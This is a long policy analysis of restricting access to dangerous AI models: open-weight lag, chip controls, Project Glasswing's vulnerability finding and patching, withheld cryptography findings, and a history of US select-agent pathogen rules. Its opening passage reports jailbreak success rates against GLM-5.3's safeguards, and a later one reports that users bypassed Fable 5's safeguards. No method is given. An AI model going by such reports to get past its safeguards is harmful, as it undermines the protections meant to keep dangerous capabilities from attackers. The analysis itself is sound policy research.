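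Unauthorised users may take over an approved account, break the rules on their own account or word their requests to get past the safeguards, none of which requires having the weights or being able to train a model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's in this study, and more sophisticated techniques might work better.

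### Training costs and computing power

A restriction holds for less time as training gets cheaper, because more developers can afford to build an equivalent model. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that training DeepSeek V3, released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. DeepSeek V3 scored higher on Epoch's index.

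A simple formula shows how costs and computing power combine. Suppose that a model costs k times as much as a rival can spend, that the cost of building an equivalent falls by a factor of g each year, and that the rival's computing budget grows by a factor of h. The rival can afford an equivalent after

ln k / ln(gh) years

With invented values of k = 10, g = 3 and h = 2, the wait is about 1.3 years. If chip controls stop the rival's budget from growing, h is 1 and the wait rises to 2.1 years. If costs fall fivefold each year and the budget still doubles, the wait is one year. The formula leaves out the time needed to do the work and assumes that the rival knows how to do it.

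Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. After about that long, a person may no longer need to rent computing power from a company that could refuse or report them.

The United States has tried to limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, but those developers could still use Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*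 (2026), reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these chips abroad.

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag, because an open-weight model falls further behind closed models until its successor arrives. If each Kimi model started about two months behind, as K3.1 Pro did, and Moonshot released one every six months, the average lag would be about five months. With one release a year, it would be about eight. These estimates assume that closed models improve steadily. If Moonshot had less computing power, its new models would probably start more than two months behind.

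The effect on restrictions may be smaller than these figures would imply, because Moonshot isn't the only source of open weights. Amazon, an American company, released the weights for Ergo when the model was 175 days behind. Even if every Chinese lab stopped publishing, American open-weight models with that lag would limit the delay to roughly six months plus the wait for the next release. Chip controls also leave existing models in circulation, and developers can improve them. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on building exploits, and two months after that model's release Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two test set-ups may differ, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large improvement.

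### "Others will have it within a year"

A common argument is that withholding a model is pointless because others will have the same capability within a year. This argument depends on four premises.

The premise that someone else will build an equivalent within a year is well supported for hacking, where the most recent estimates are all seven months or less. It is less certain for biology and for models that are an unusually large advance. AISI said it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

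The argument also assumes that the other developer will give dangerous users access. Only one developer needs to do so, and Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that even a developer that recognises the danger may not wait long. GPT-2 is a partial counterexample, since some of the organisations able to build a similar model held back their largest versions.

Those users must then be able to use the model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, but attackers can rent hardware. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to sell access to open-weight models on a black market, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. The premise that users can use the model is probably true for hacking but weaker for biology, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

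The remaining premise, that a delay of less than a year is useless, is the weakest. In the calculation from the previous section, a five-month delay removes about 8% of the outsider risk over five years if nothing else changes. If defenders use those five months to halve the later risk, the five-year total falls by about 54%. A critic can reasonably call the restriction nearly useless if they expect defenders to waste the time, but not just because the delay is short.

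Developers can also repeat the delay. If they withhold each new generation of models for five months, outsiders stay five months behind for as long as the practice lasts. Defenders benefit only if they can use the newer models in the meantime. Saxe objects that the restriction on Mythos kept it from defenders just as attackers were getting open-weight models close to the frontier.

A stronger version of the critics' argument is that an attacker needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, which may be much less capable than the best one available. If GLM-5.2 can already help a gang break into a poorly defended hospital, withholding Mythos Preview does not prevent that attack and delays only those that GLM-5.2 cannot manage. A restriction is therefore most useful on the first model that makes a particular harm possible, and it stops being useful against that harm once an open-weight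 model can do the same.

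## What defenders gain from the delay

A delay of a few months lowers long-run risk much more if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses, because attackers who later get an equivalent model have fewer to exploit. In the calculation above, these fixes lower f, the share of the outsider risk that remains after the restriction ends.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued for this kind of work two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper proposed adaptation as a complement to controls on what developers build and who can use their systems, because those controls get harder to maintain as the number of developers grows.

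### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people learn what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when the models that would let them do it become widely available.

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards. She agrees with them that misuse could be catastrophic and that society is unprepared for it. But she objects that, although the best model costs more to train each year, matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop anyone from getting help with hacking the power grid, it must watch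 more people every year, using ever smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, as an access restriction does. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps people with steps towards a bioweapon. Defenders can then start preparing before the dangerous model exists, so the buffer can be longer than the restriction.

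Toner does not promise that this will be enough. Several new threats might arrive at once, or the repairs might take too long. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use such a buffer. On April 7, Anthropic (2026) named eleven founding partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 40 other organisations also received Mythos Preview. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security work.

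On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October, the company merged the programme with its scheme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

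By May 22, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of what the partners repair in their own products is invisible to outsiders. Anthropic does publish counts for open-source software, which it scans itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compiled the latest from Anthropic's dashboard of November 2:

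| Stage | Open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models flagged | 37,966 |
| Outside firms checked | 6,376 |
| Outside firms judged valid | about 6,000 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

There were about 12% as many patches as reports, and under 2% as many patches as candidates. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, so the stages are not strict subsets of one another. The share judged valid, 94.2%, is also inflated by duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

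VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, and calls the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Its figure counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the vulnerability report. The larger figure is the better measure of how much safer the software has become, but it is still small after seven months.

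The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Outsiders do have some evidence about the partners' own products. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product once they have a fix, so the open-source count probably understates what defenders achieved.

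### How much the restricted model added

Better access to Mythos Preview may explain only part of this increase. In its June 2026 review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

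The advance in finding flaws was less clear. High- and critical-severity disclosures by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, but Glasswing also paid for far more searching than usual. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code. Curl, a heavily audited programming library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, gained very little from Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

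Epoch AI found a clearer advantage in sorting real flaws from false ones. Mythos Preview can often build a working attack, which proves that a flaw is real and saves people time checking it.

If public models can already find most flaws, the restriction hurt defenders outside Glasswing less than critics feared, while attackers went without Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, where its lead was clearest. Anthropic's figures fit this reading, with business customers using the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work this fast mostly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

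On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Fable 5 passes requests about risky subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore got most of the model's general ability but was not supposed to be able to use its hacking skill. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. The US government soon objected that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model.

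Defenders' buffer against hacking ended in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and the first open-weight one appeared less than three months later.

### From a known flaw to a repaired machine

A software flaw remains useful to attackers until someone confirms and reports it, the maintainer writes and releases a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it. AI has made finding flaws much faster than completing these steps.

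By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were recent, maintainers were already overloaded, and some fix flaws without announcing it. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic's own staff could not keep up with the findings either. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service lets projects receive findings directly. According to Cornelißen, it has sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports, which moves much of the checking to the volunteers. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor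 flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. The maintainers now handle low- and medium-severity reports in public because so many arrive.

Once a patch exists, installing it often takes weeks or months. Just Security points out that schools, hospitals and utilities may be unable to afford good defences, and that some run old systems that no longer receive patches. Publishing a patch can also increase the risk to people who are slow to install it, because attackers can work out the flaw from the change in the code, as in the Firefox attacks described above.

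A rough formula shows how these losses combine. Suppose that defenders find a share p of the flaws attackers would use, maintainers fix a share q of those, and users install the fixes on a share s of machines. The share of the risk that remains is then

f = 1 − pqs

With invented values of 80%, 60% and 70%, f is 0.66, and a five-month delay lowers the outsider risk over five years by about 39%. If q is only 12%, roughly the ratio of patches to reports in Glasswing's open-source work, f is 0.93 and the reduction shrinks to 14%, compared with 8% from the delay alone. When q is that low, finding every remaining flaw would barely help, so defenders would gain more from getting more flaws fixed.

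The formula treats all flaws and machines as equally dangerous. Maintainers who fix the worst flaws first will do better than it implies. But attackers can choose among the flaws that remain, and one may be enough to get into a network, so the true f could be higher.

Defenders also have less time because different people increasingly find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,670 Glasswing findings marked as duplicates on November 2, up from 2 two months earlier, though such a sudden jump may partly reflect record-keeping. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more rediscovery. From January 1, 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with a serious flaw before making it public, and 45 days for other flaws. The old limit was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for months. Anthropic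 makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical specifications, where a fix can take much longer.

Defenders can also protect themselves without waiting for a patch. Anthropic recommends multi-factor authentication, safer default settings on networks and detailed logs that help staff detect an attack. In an emergency, an organisation can take an exposed service partly offline for a few days, though this is easier for a news site than for a hospital.

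### A delay with a defined end

Withholding is easier to justify when defenders already have a replacement for whatever is weak. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

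The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards body NIST has approved standards for it, and Anthropic and OpenAI say these rely on different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. Once an organisation has switched, the withheld findings can't be used against its new connections. The two companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to move their critical systems sooner.

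Others have begun to hurry too. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on December 2 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that those operators already faced a January 1 deadline under the agency's rules. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in supporting a faster move.

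The delay has a clear end only for organisations that have set a date for switching. Much of the internet has not set one, and old devices may never switch. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded and may be able to decode later. The weaknesses may not stay secret until everyone is ready. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third developer could plausibly do the same.

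Secrecy has also made the threat harder for defenders to judge. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week of rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were about to become vulnerable. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms or said whether the findings broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. People also confused the withheld findings with Anthropic's separate, published research on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Those weaknesses do not appear serious enough to stop anyone from using the algorithms, and the NSA has not announced plans to abandon the one it relies on.

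An organisation that uses several kinds of old cryptography cannot tell from the statement which to replace first. But naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, and the advice to move to the new standards is the same whichever ones are weak. Withholding the details therefore harms defenders less than it would with an ordinary software flaw, which a maintainer cannot repair without knowing what it is.

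### Why biology needs an earlier start

Project Glasswing worked as well as it did because defenders can use the same search that helps attackers to find what to repair. Just Security considers the approach unusually well suited to cybersecurity for this reason. A model that designs a dangerous virus does not also produce a vaccine, which needs testing, factories and people willing to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, but it was still more than twice as long as the restriction on Mythos-level hacking lasted.

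Most of Toner's examples of biological defences are therefore things to build before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. They include vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, factories that can expand production quickly, stocks of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. She argued that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests showed that models were close to having this capability.

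*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also argues for preparing before a model makes the danger obvious. It calls Glasswing an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. It argues that improvising in a similar way would be more dangerous in biology, because pathogens replicate themselves and attack is easier than defence. The danger is also harder to recognise. A hacking model can attack a computer directly, while a biology model can only help a person who still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Its ability to cause harm is likely to grow gradually, with no single test result that everyone accepts as a warning.

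Scores on SecureBio's index of biological ability, which combines several benchmarks, have risen across successive generations of models. The index is a useful warning, but a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model would help a novice do more in a laboratory.

The organisation asks the US government to do three things:

- Require independent tests of biological ability for any model the government buys or deploys, and protect developers from some liability if they submit to testing and fix what the testers find.
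- Standardise the tests so that scores are comparable between models and over time.
- Keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default.

These measures would give defenders more time to prepare, by providing earlier warning and slowing the spread of the capability. They would not produce a vaccine or stockpile masks, so they would reduce the later risk only if someone else did that work in the meantime.

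### Whether restriction takes money from resilience

The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that restricting models can discourage patching and the upgrading of old systems. It warns that governments and companies are neglecting both while they put money and attention into keeping models away from bad actors. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million in 2027 from the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure. It also criticises an executive order of June 2 for setting up federal screening of new models but staying vague about better defences.

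The article does not show that the restrictions caused the proposed cut, or that the money would go to access controls. Developers pay for most of those controls. In Glasswing, the restriction came with extra money for defence, and Anthropic could give defenders a head start only because it had kept the model from everyone else. Restrictions more plausibly compete with defence for officials' attention, since the same few people may have to handle both export orders and warnings to hospitals.

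Toner's position answers much of the objection, because she supports a short delay for a particular capability and wants most of the effort to go into defence. Stimson nearly agrees, conceding that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its criticism applies more strongly to restrictions with no planned end and no accompanying defensive work. A hospital with software that nobody patches any more gains almost nothing from a five-month delay unless somebody pays to replace the software, and Congress could fund that without lifting any restriction.

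## Pathogen access rules and risk inside laboratories

US rules on dangerous pathogens have been in force since 1997, long enough to show what can happen inside the institutions that keep access. In that time the government has paid for many new laboratories, some of them have had serious accidents, and the FBI has blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on an Army scientist who worked with anthrax. Most of this has causes other than the access rules, so it does not prove that shutting outsiders out makes insiders more dangerous.

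### A mail order for plague bacteria

In May 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. He had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, but no law prevented anyone from acquiring the bacteria. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that the supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed false information on a forged letterhead and gave his home address as a laboratory's. The supplier approved his account and shipped the vials four days after his order.

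Harris had phoned to complain about the wait, and his description of his planned experiments made the staff suspicious. They alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and police later found the unopened vials in the glove compartment of his car. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

Congress responded with a law in April 1996 that required the government to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Morse, a CDC scientist, co-chaired the committee that designed the framework. When the rules took effect in April 1997, the list had 42 entries, and anyone who shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the CDC. But the law did not regulate possession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009). A laboratory that had anthrax did not have to report it unless it shipped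 some or received more.

This gap became a problem in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain, the one in the letters. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not shipped or received anthrax since 1997 did not have to register.

In October 2001, Congress then passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. The act also barred several groups from possessing select agents, including convicted felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully and most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required laboratories that possessed or used select agents to register, and required background checks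 on everyone with access. It also extended the rules to pathogens that affect only animals or plants.

### What a laboratory and a scientist must do

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the resulting system together as the Federal Select Agent Program. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Report of the Working Group on Strengthening the Biosecurity* (2009) and the Congressional Research Service describe what a laboratory has to do:

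1. It applies to one of the two agencies and names a "responsible official", who must make sure that it follows the rules.
2. That official and the owners of a private laboratory undergo an FBI background check.
3. The laboratory writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the agencies review them.
4. Inspectors visit. In 2009, the CDC announced its inspections in advance and made them at least once every three years.
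5. The laboratory keeps records of its select agents and asks for permission before each transfer.

Before a scientist can work with a select agent, the laboratory must decide that the scientist has a legitimate need for it and send identifying information, such as fingerprints, to the government. The FBI searches databases to see whether the scientist is in a barred category, and the Select Agent Program then grants or refuses access. In 2012 the government cut the maximum length of an approval from five years to three, and the FBI keeps checking some databases while an approval is in effect.

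Very few applicants fail the check. The National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability* (2009), a chapter from a study by the main US scientific advisory body, reports 192 rejections among 31,349 applications, or 0.6%. It notes that the check could be too lax, or that laboratories could be screening out ineligible people before they apply. The Federal Select Agent Program refused 18 people in 2024, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

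### Bruce Ivins and the limits of background checks

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a longtime scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

As part of that evidence, the FBI had genetically matched the spores in the letters to a flask of anthrax that Ivins kept. In 2011 a National Academies committee that reviewed the science concluded that it was consistent with the spores having come from that flask, but could not by itself prove where they came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case or decide whether Ivins was guilty.

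If the FBI is right that Ivins carried out this attack, the access rules neither caused nor prevented it, because he already worked on anthrax for the Army. The background checks that Congress introduced afterwards would probably not have excluded him either. *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013) reports that Ivins had committed burglaries over a period of 20 years, but nobody had caught him and he had told only his psychiatrists. A search of criminal records would not have found the burglaries.

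After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked several panels whether it should examine laboratory staff more closely. Such screening is difficult because would-be attackers are extremely rare. The National Academies' chapter gives an example from a 2003 study of lie detectors, in which 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight of the spies pass.

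Select agent laboratories had about 15,300 cleared people in 2009. If one of them were planning an attack and the error rates were the same, the first setting would flag about 2,400 innocent people. The second would flag only about 60, but would miss the attacker four times out of five.

The committee rejected lie detectors and found no psychological test that could reliably identify a future terrorist. It put more trust in colleagues and managers, because people who plan violence usually show signs of it beforehand, and recommended training staff to recognise those signs. It also recommended recording who has access to each agent, and when, instead of relying on inventories of vials. Another chapter of the same study, the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), explains that someone could take an undetectably small amount from a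 vial, leave the vial in place, and grow a large culture in a day or less.

Culp thinks the panels were too trusting. He cites a group of six psychiatrists and three other experts who reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records after his death. The Army had not read those records, though Ivins had repeatedly given it permission. The group concluded that the records would have led the Army to deny him access to anthrax long before 2001, and that the attack was preventable.

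That is a serious criticism of the Army, but it is weaker evidence for reading every scientist's records, because the reviewers already knew whom the FBI blamed and one man's file cannot show how many harmless scientists would look just as worrying. Some scientists might also avoid treatment if their employer could read about it.

In October 2012 the government tightened the rules for 13 especially dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, which include anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories that hold them must assess whether staff are suitable, before and after giving them access. They must also brief staff on insider threats every year and put three physical barriers around the agents. The rules let laboratories decide how to assess staff. The government did not require three measures that Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, had called for: video monitoring, psychological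 assessments and a two-person rule, under which nobody works with the most dangerous pathogens alone.

Cameras and a two-person rule avoid the problem of false accusations because they apply to everyone and don't require predicting who is dangerous. They cost money and slow the work, but they make it harder to take a sample unseen. They would be just as useful if the government lifted every restriction on outsiders. AI companies could use similar controls on staff who handle unreleased models.

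### Why there were more insiders

The number of laboratories where insiders could work with the most dangerous pathogens grew quickly after 2001. Maximum-containment laboratories are built for agents that cause life-threatening disease and have no vaccine or treatment. According to the National Academies, the United States had two before 1990, five before the 2001 attacks and at least 15 by 2009. These figures include laboratories still under development, and only seven were operating in 2009.

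The number of people cleared to work with select agents has fallen since then:

| Date | Registered institutions | Cleared people |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | about 390 | about 15,300 |
| End of 2012 | over 400 | about 13,200 |
| End of 2024 | 230 | 8,902 |

Ebright has argued that the expansion made the country less safe, because every additional laboratory or person with access is another opportunity for an accident, a theft or a deliberate release. The US government's audit office made a similar point to Congress about accidents. If each cleared person has the same small chance of causing a disaster, doubling the number of people about doubles the risk. A new building with well-trained staff may be safer than an old one, but unless the newcomers were much safer than the people already there, Ebright is probably right that the total risk from insiders rose.

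The access rules did not necessarily cause the rise. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that federal funding for civilian biodefence grew from $690 million in 2001 to $5.4 billion in 2008. Universities built high-containment laboratories partly to compete for this money. One federal programme set up 11 regional research centres that involved nearly 500 lead scientists, most of them new to biodefence, at almost 300 institutions. Congress was reacting to the anthrax letters, and would very likely have funded this research even if it had left the 1996 access rules unchanged.

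The rules themselves tended to reduce the number of people with access. About 200 institutions destroyed their select agents or gave them to others rather than register, and several prominent scientists said they would leave the field. With the same funding and no new rules, more people would probably have had access, and nobody would have had to check them.

The later fall also suggests that the rules did not cause the earlier growth. The number of cleared people fell by about 42% between 2009 and 2024, although the rules stayed in force and became stricter for Tier 1 agents. The government removed some agents from the list during this period, which may explain part of the fall.

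Very little of the growth therefore looks like displacement, meaning insider risk that rose because the law shut outsiders out. The rules could still have caused some displacement in two ways. Congress may have been more willing to pay for new laboratories because the background checks made them seem safe. Managers may also have relaxed other precautions once the FBI had approved their staff. The National Academies' chapter warns of this kind of complacency, using the example of a company that introduces an honesty test and then stops using cameras to prevent theft. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

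### The cost to research

If access rules slow work on vaccines and treatments, they can also raise the risk from outsiders. In the earlier calculation, lost defences raise f, the share of the outsider risk that remains after a restriction ends. Pathogen rules have no planned end, but an attacker who gets around them would face a population with fewer protections.

Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for such an effect by comparing the number of research papers per million dollars of US funding before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, as a control.

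| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a paper on the unregulated control bacterium also rose, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Compared with that control, a paper on anthrax became about 3.7 times as expensive and a paper on Ebola about 1.5 times.

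Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high containment. The sudden increase in funding may also have raised the cost per paper, since new laboratories and newcomers to a field take time to produce results. Anthrax and Ebola were both select agents, yet the cost per paper rose much more for anthrax, so something other than the rules probably contributed. The increase in funding after the anthrax letters is an obvious candidate.

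The number of papers published each year on the two pathogens rose markedly after 2002, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The study shows that research became less efficient, and that the rules may be one of the reasons. The Scientist's headline for its article on the study, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, overstates these results.

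Casadevall and Relman, two microbiologists, warned in 2010 that the rules could leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. The government is more likely to list a pathogen if it has no vaccine or treatment, but listing makes it harder to develop one.

Casadevall and Relman's main example was anthrax. The bacterium needs both its toxins and its capsule, a protective outer coat, to be fully virulent. Scientists can study the toxins in a weakened strain that is exempt from the rules, but the rules covered all strains with a capsule, including weakened ones. Casadevall and Relman found 1,049 papers on the toxins but only 171 on the capsule, even though experiments had shown that parts of the capsule could work as a vaccine. They thought the rules were the most likely explanation for the difference. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they did not compare the numbers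 from before and after the rules, and researchers are also interested in the toxins as possible cancer treatments.

A stronger example is soybean rust, a crop disease. The government removed the fungus that causes it from the list, partly because farmers urgently needed research on how to control it. But *Trimming tiers* reports that the government has changed Tier 1, the group of most tightly controlled agents, only twice, both times to add an agent, and has published no criteria for removing one.

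Many laboratories may also have discarded their microbe collections when the rules came in, according to anecdotal evidence that Casadevall and Relman cite. Investigators need such collections to trace the source of an outbreak or attack. Morse replies that the Select Agent Program worked hard to find new holders for unwanted collections, and that some might have been lost anyway for lack of money.

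Most scientists in the field accept the need for rules, though the rules have made their work harder. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, over 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

### Accidents at registered laboratories

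Registration does not prevent accidents. In 2004, three researchers at Boston University caught tularemia, a serious bacterial disease, after someone mistakenly sent their laboratory a dangerous strain instead of a harmless one. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after leaning into a contaminated safety cabinet to clean it. The university did not report the exposure promptly. The CDC later found a dozen rule violations there and suspended the university's registration.

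In June 2014, CDC staff in Atlanta failed to kill a batch of anthrax before sending it to colleagues in less secure laboratories. Dozens of people may have been exposed, but none fell ill. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending live anthrax spores to laboratories in many US states and several other countries for about a decade. Staff there had believed that radiation had killed the spores.

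In three of these four cases, people handled dangerous material because they thought it was harmless. The same mistakes could have happened if outsiders had also been free to hold select agents.

The rules may have contributed to the Dugway shipments because they exempt dead organisms. A company that wants to test an anthrax detector can avoid registration by asking for killed spores. If the killing fails, live anthrax goes to people without suitable protection. That would be a small case of displacement. But companies also have good safety reasons to prefer dead spores, so many would have asked for them anyway.

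Reports of smaller incidents are common. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents, 639 of them for releases. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) received 273 reports of releases in 2024, none of which caused illness. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, even if the agent never leaves the laboratory. The programme also says that, since 2003, work with select agents in the laboratories it regulates has killed no laboratory workers and caused no known illness among the public. This record is reassuring, but it depends on laboratories reporting incidents, which Texas A&M failed to do promptly.

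In the early years of the rules, government inspectors found that 11 of the 15 universities and all eight of the state, local and private laboratories they inspected did not fully comply. By 2009 the health department had fined 12 organisations a total of about $1.9 million.

Select agents have also turned up at places not registered to hold them. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes a September 2026 government notice that reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Some were samples left behind by departed staff, and others had outdated names on their labels. The CDC has proposed a special form for reporting such finds.

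### Whether the rules stopped any outsider

The Harris case is still the best evidence that the rules can stop outsiders, although it happened before they existed. In 1995, alert staff caught Harris only after the vials were on their way, and prosecutors had to rely on a fraud charge. Today he would need a registered laboratory, FBI approval and permission for the shipment, and a forged letterhead would not be enough. The rules also made unauthorised possession a crime.

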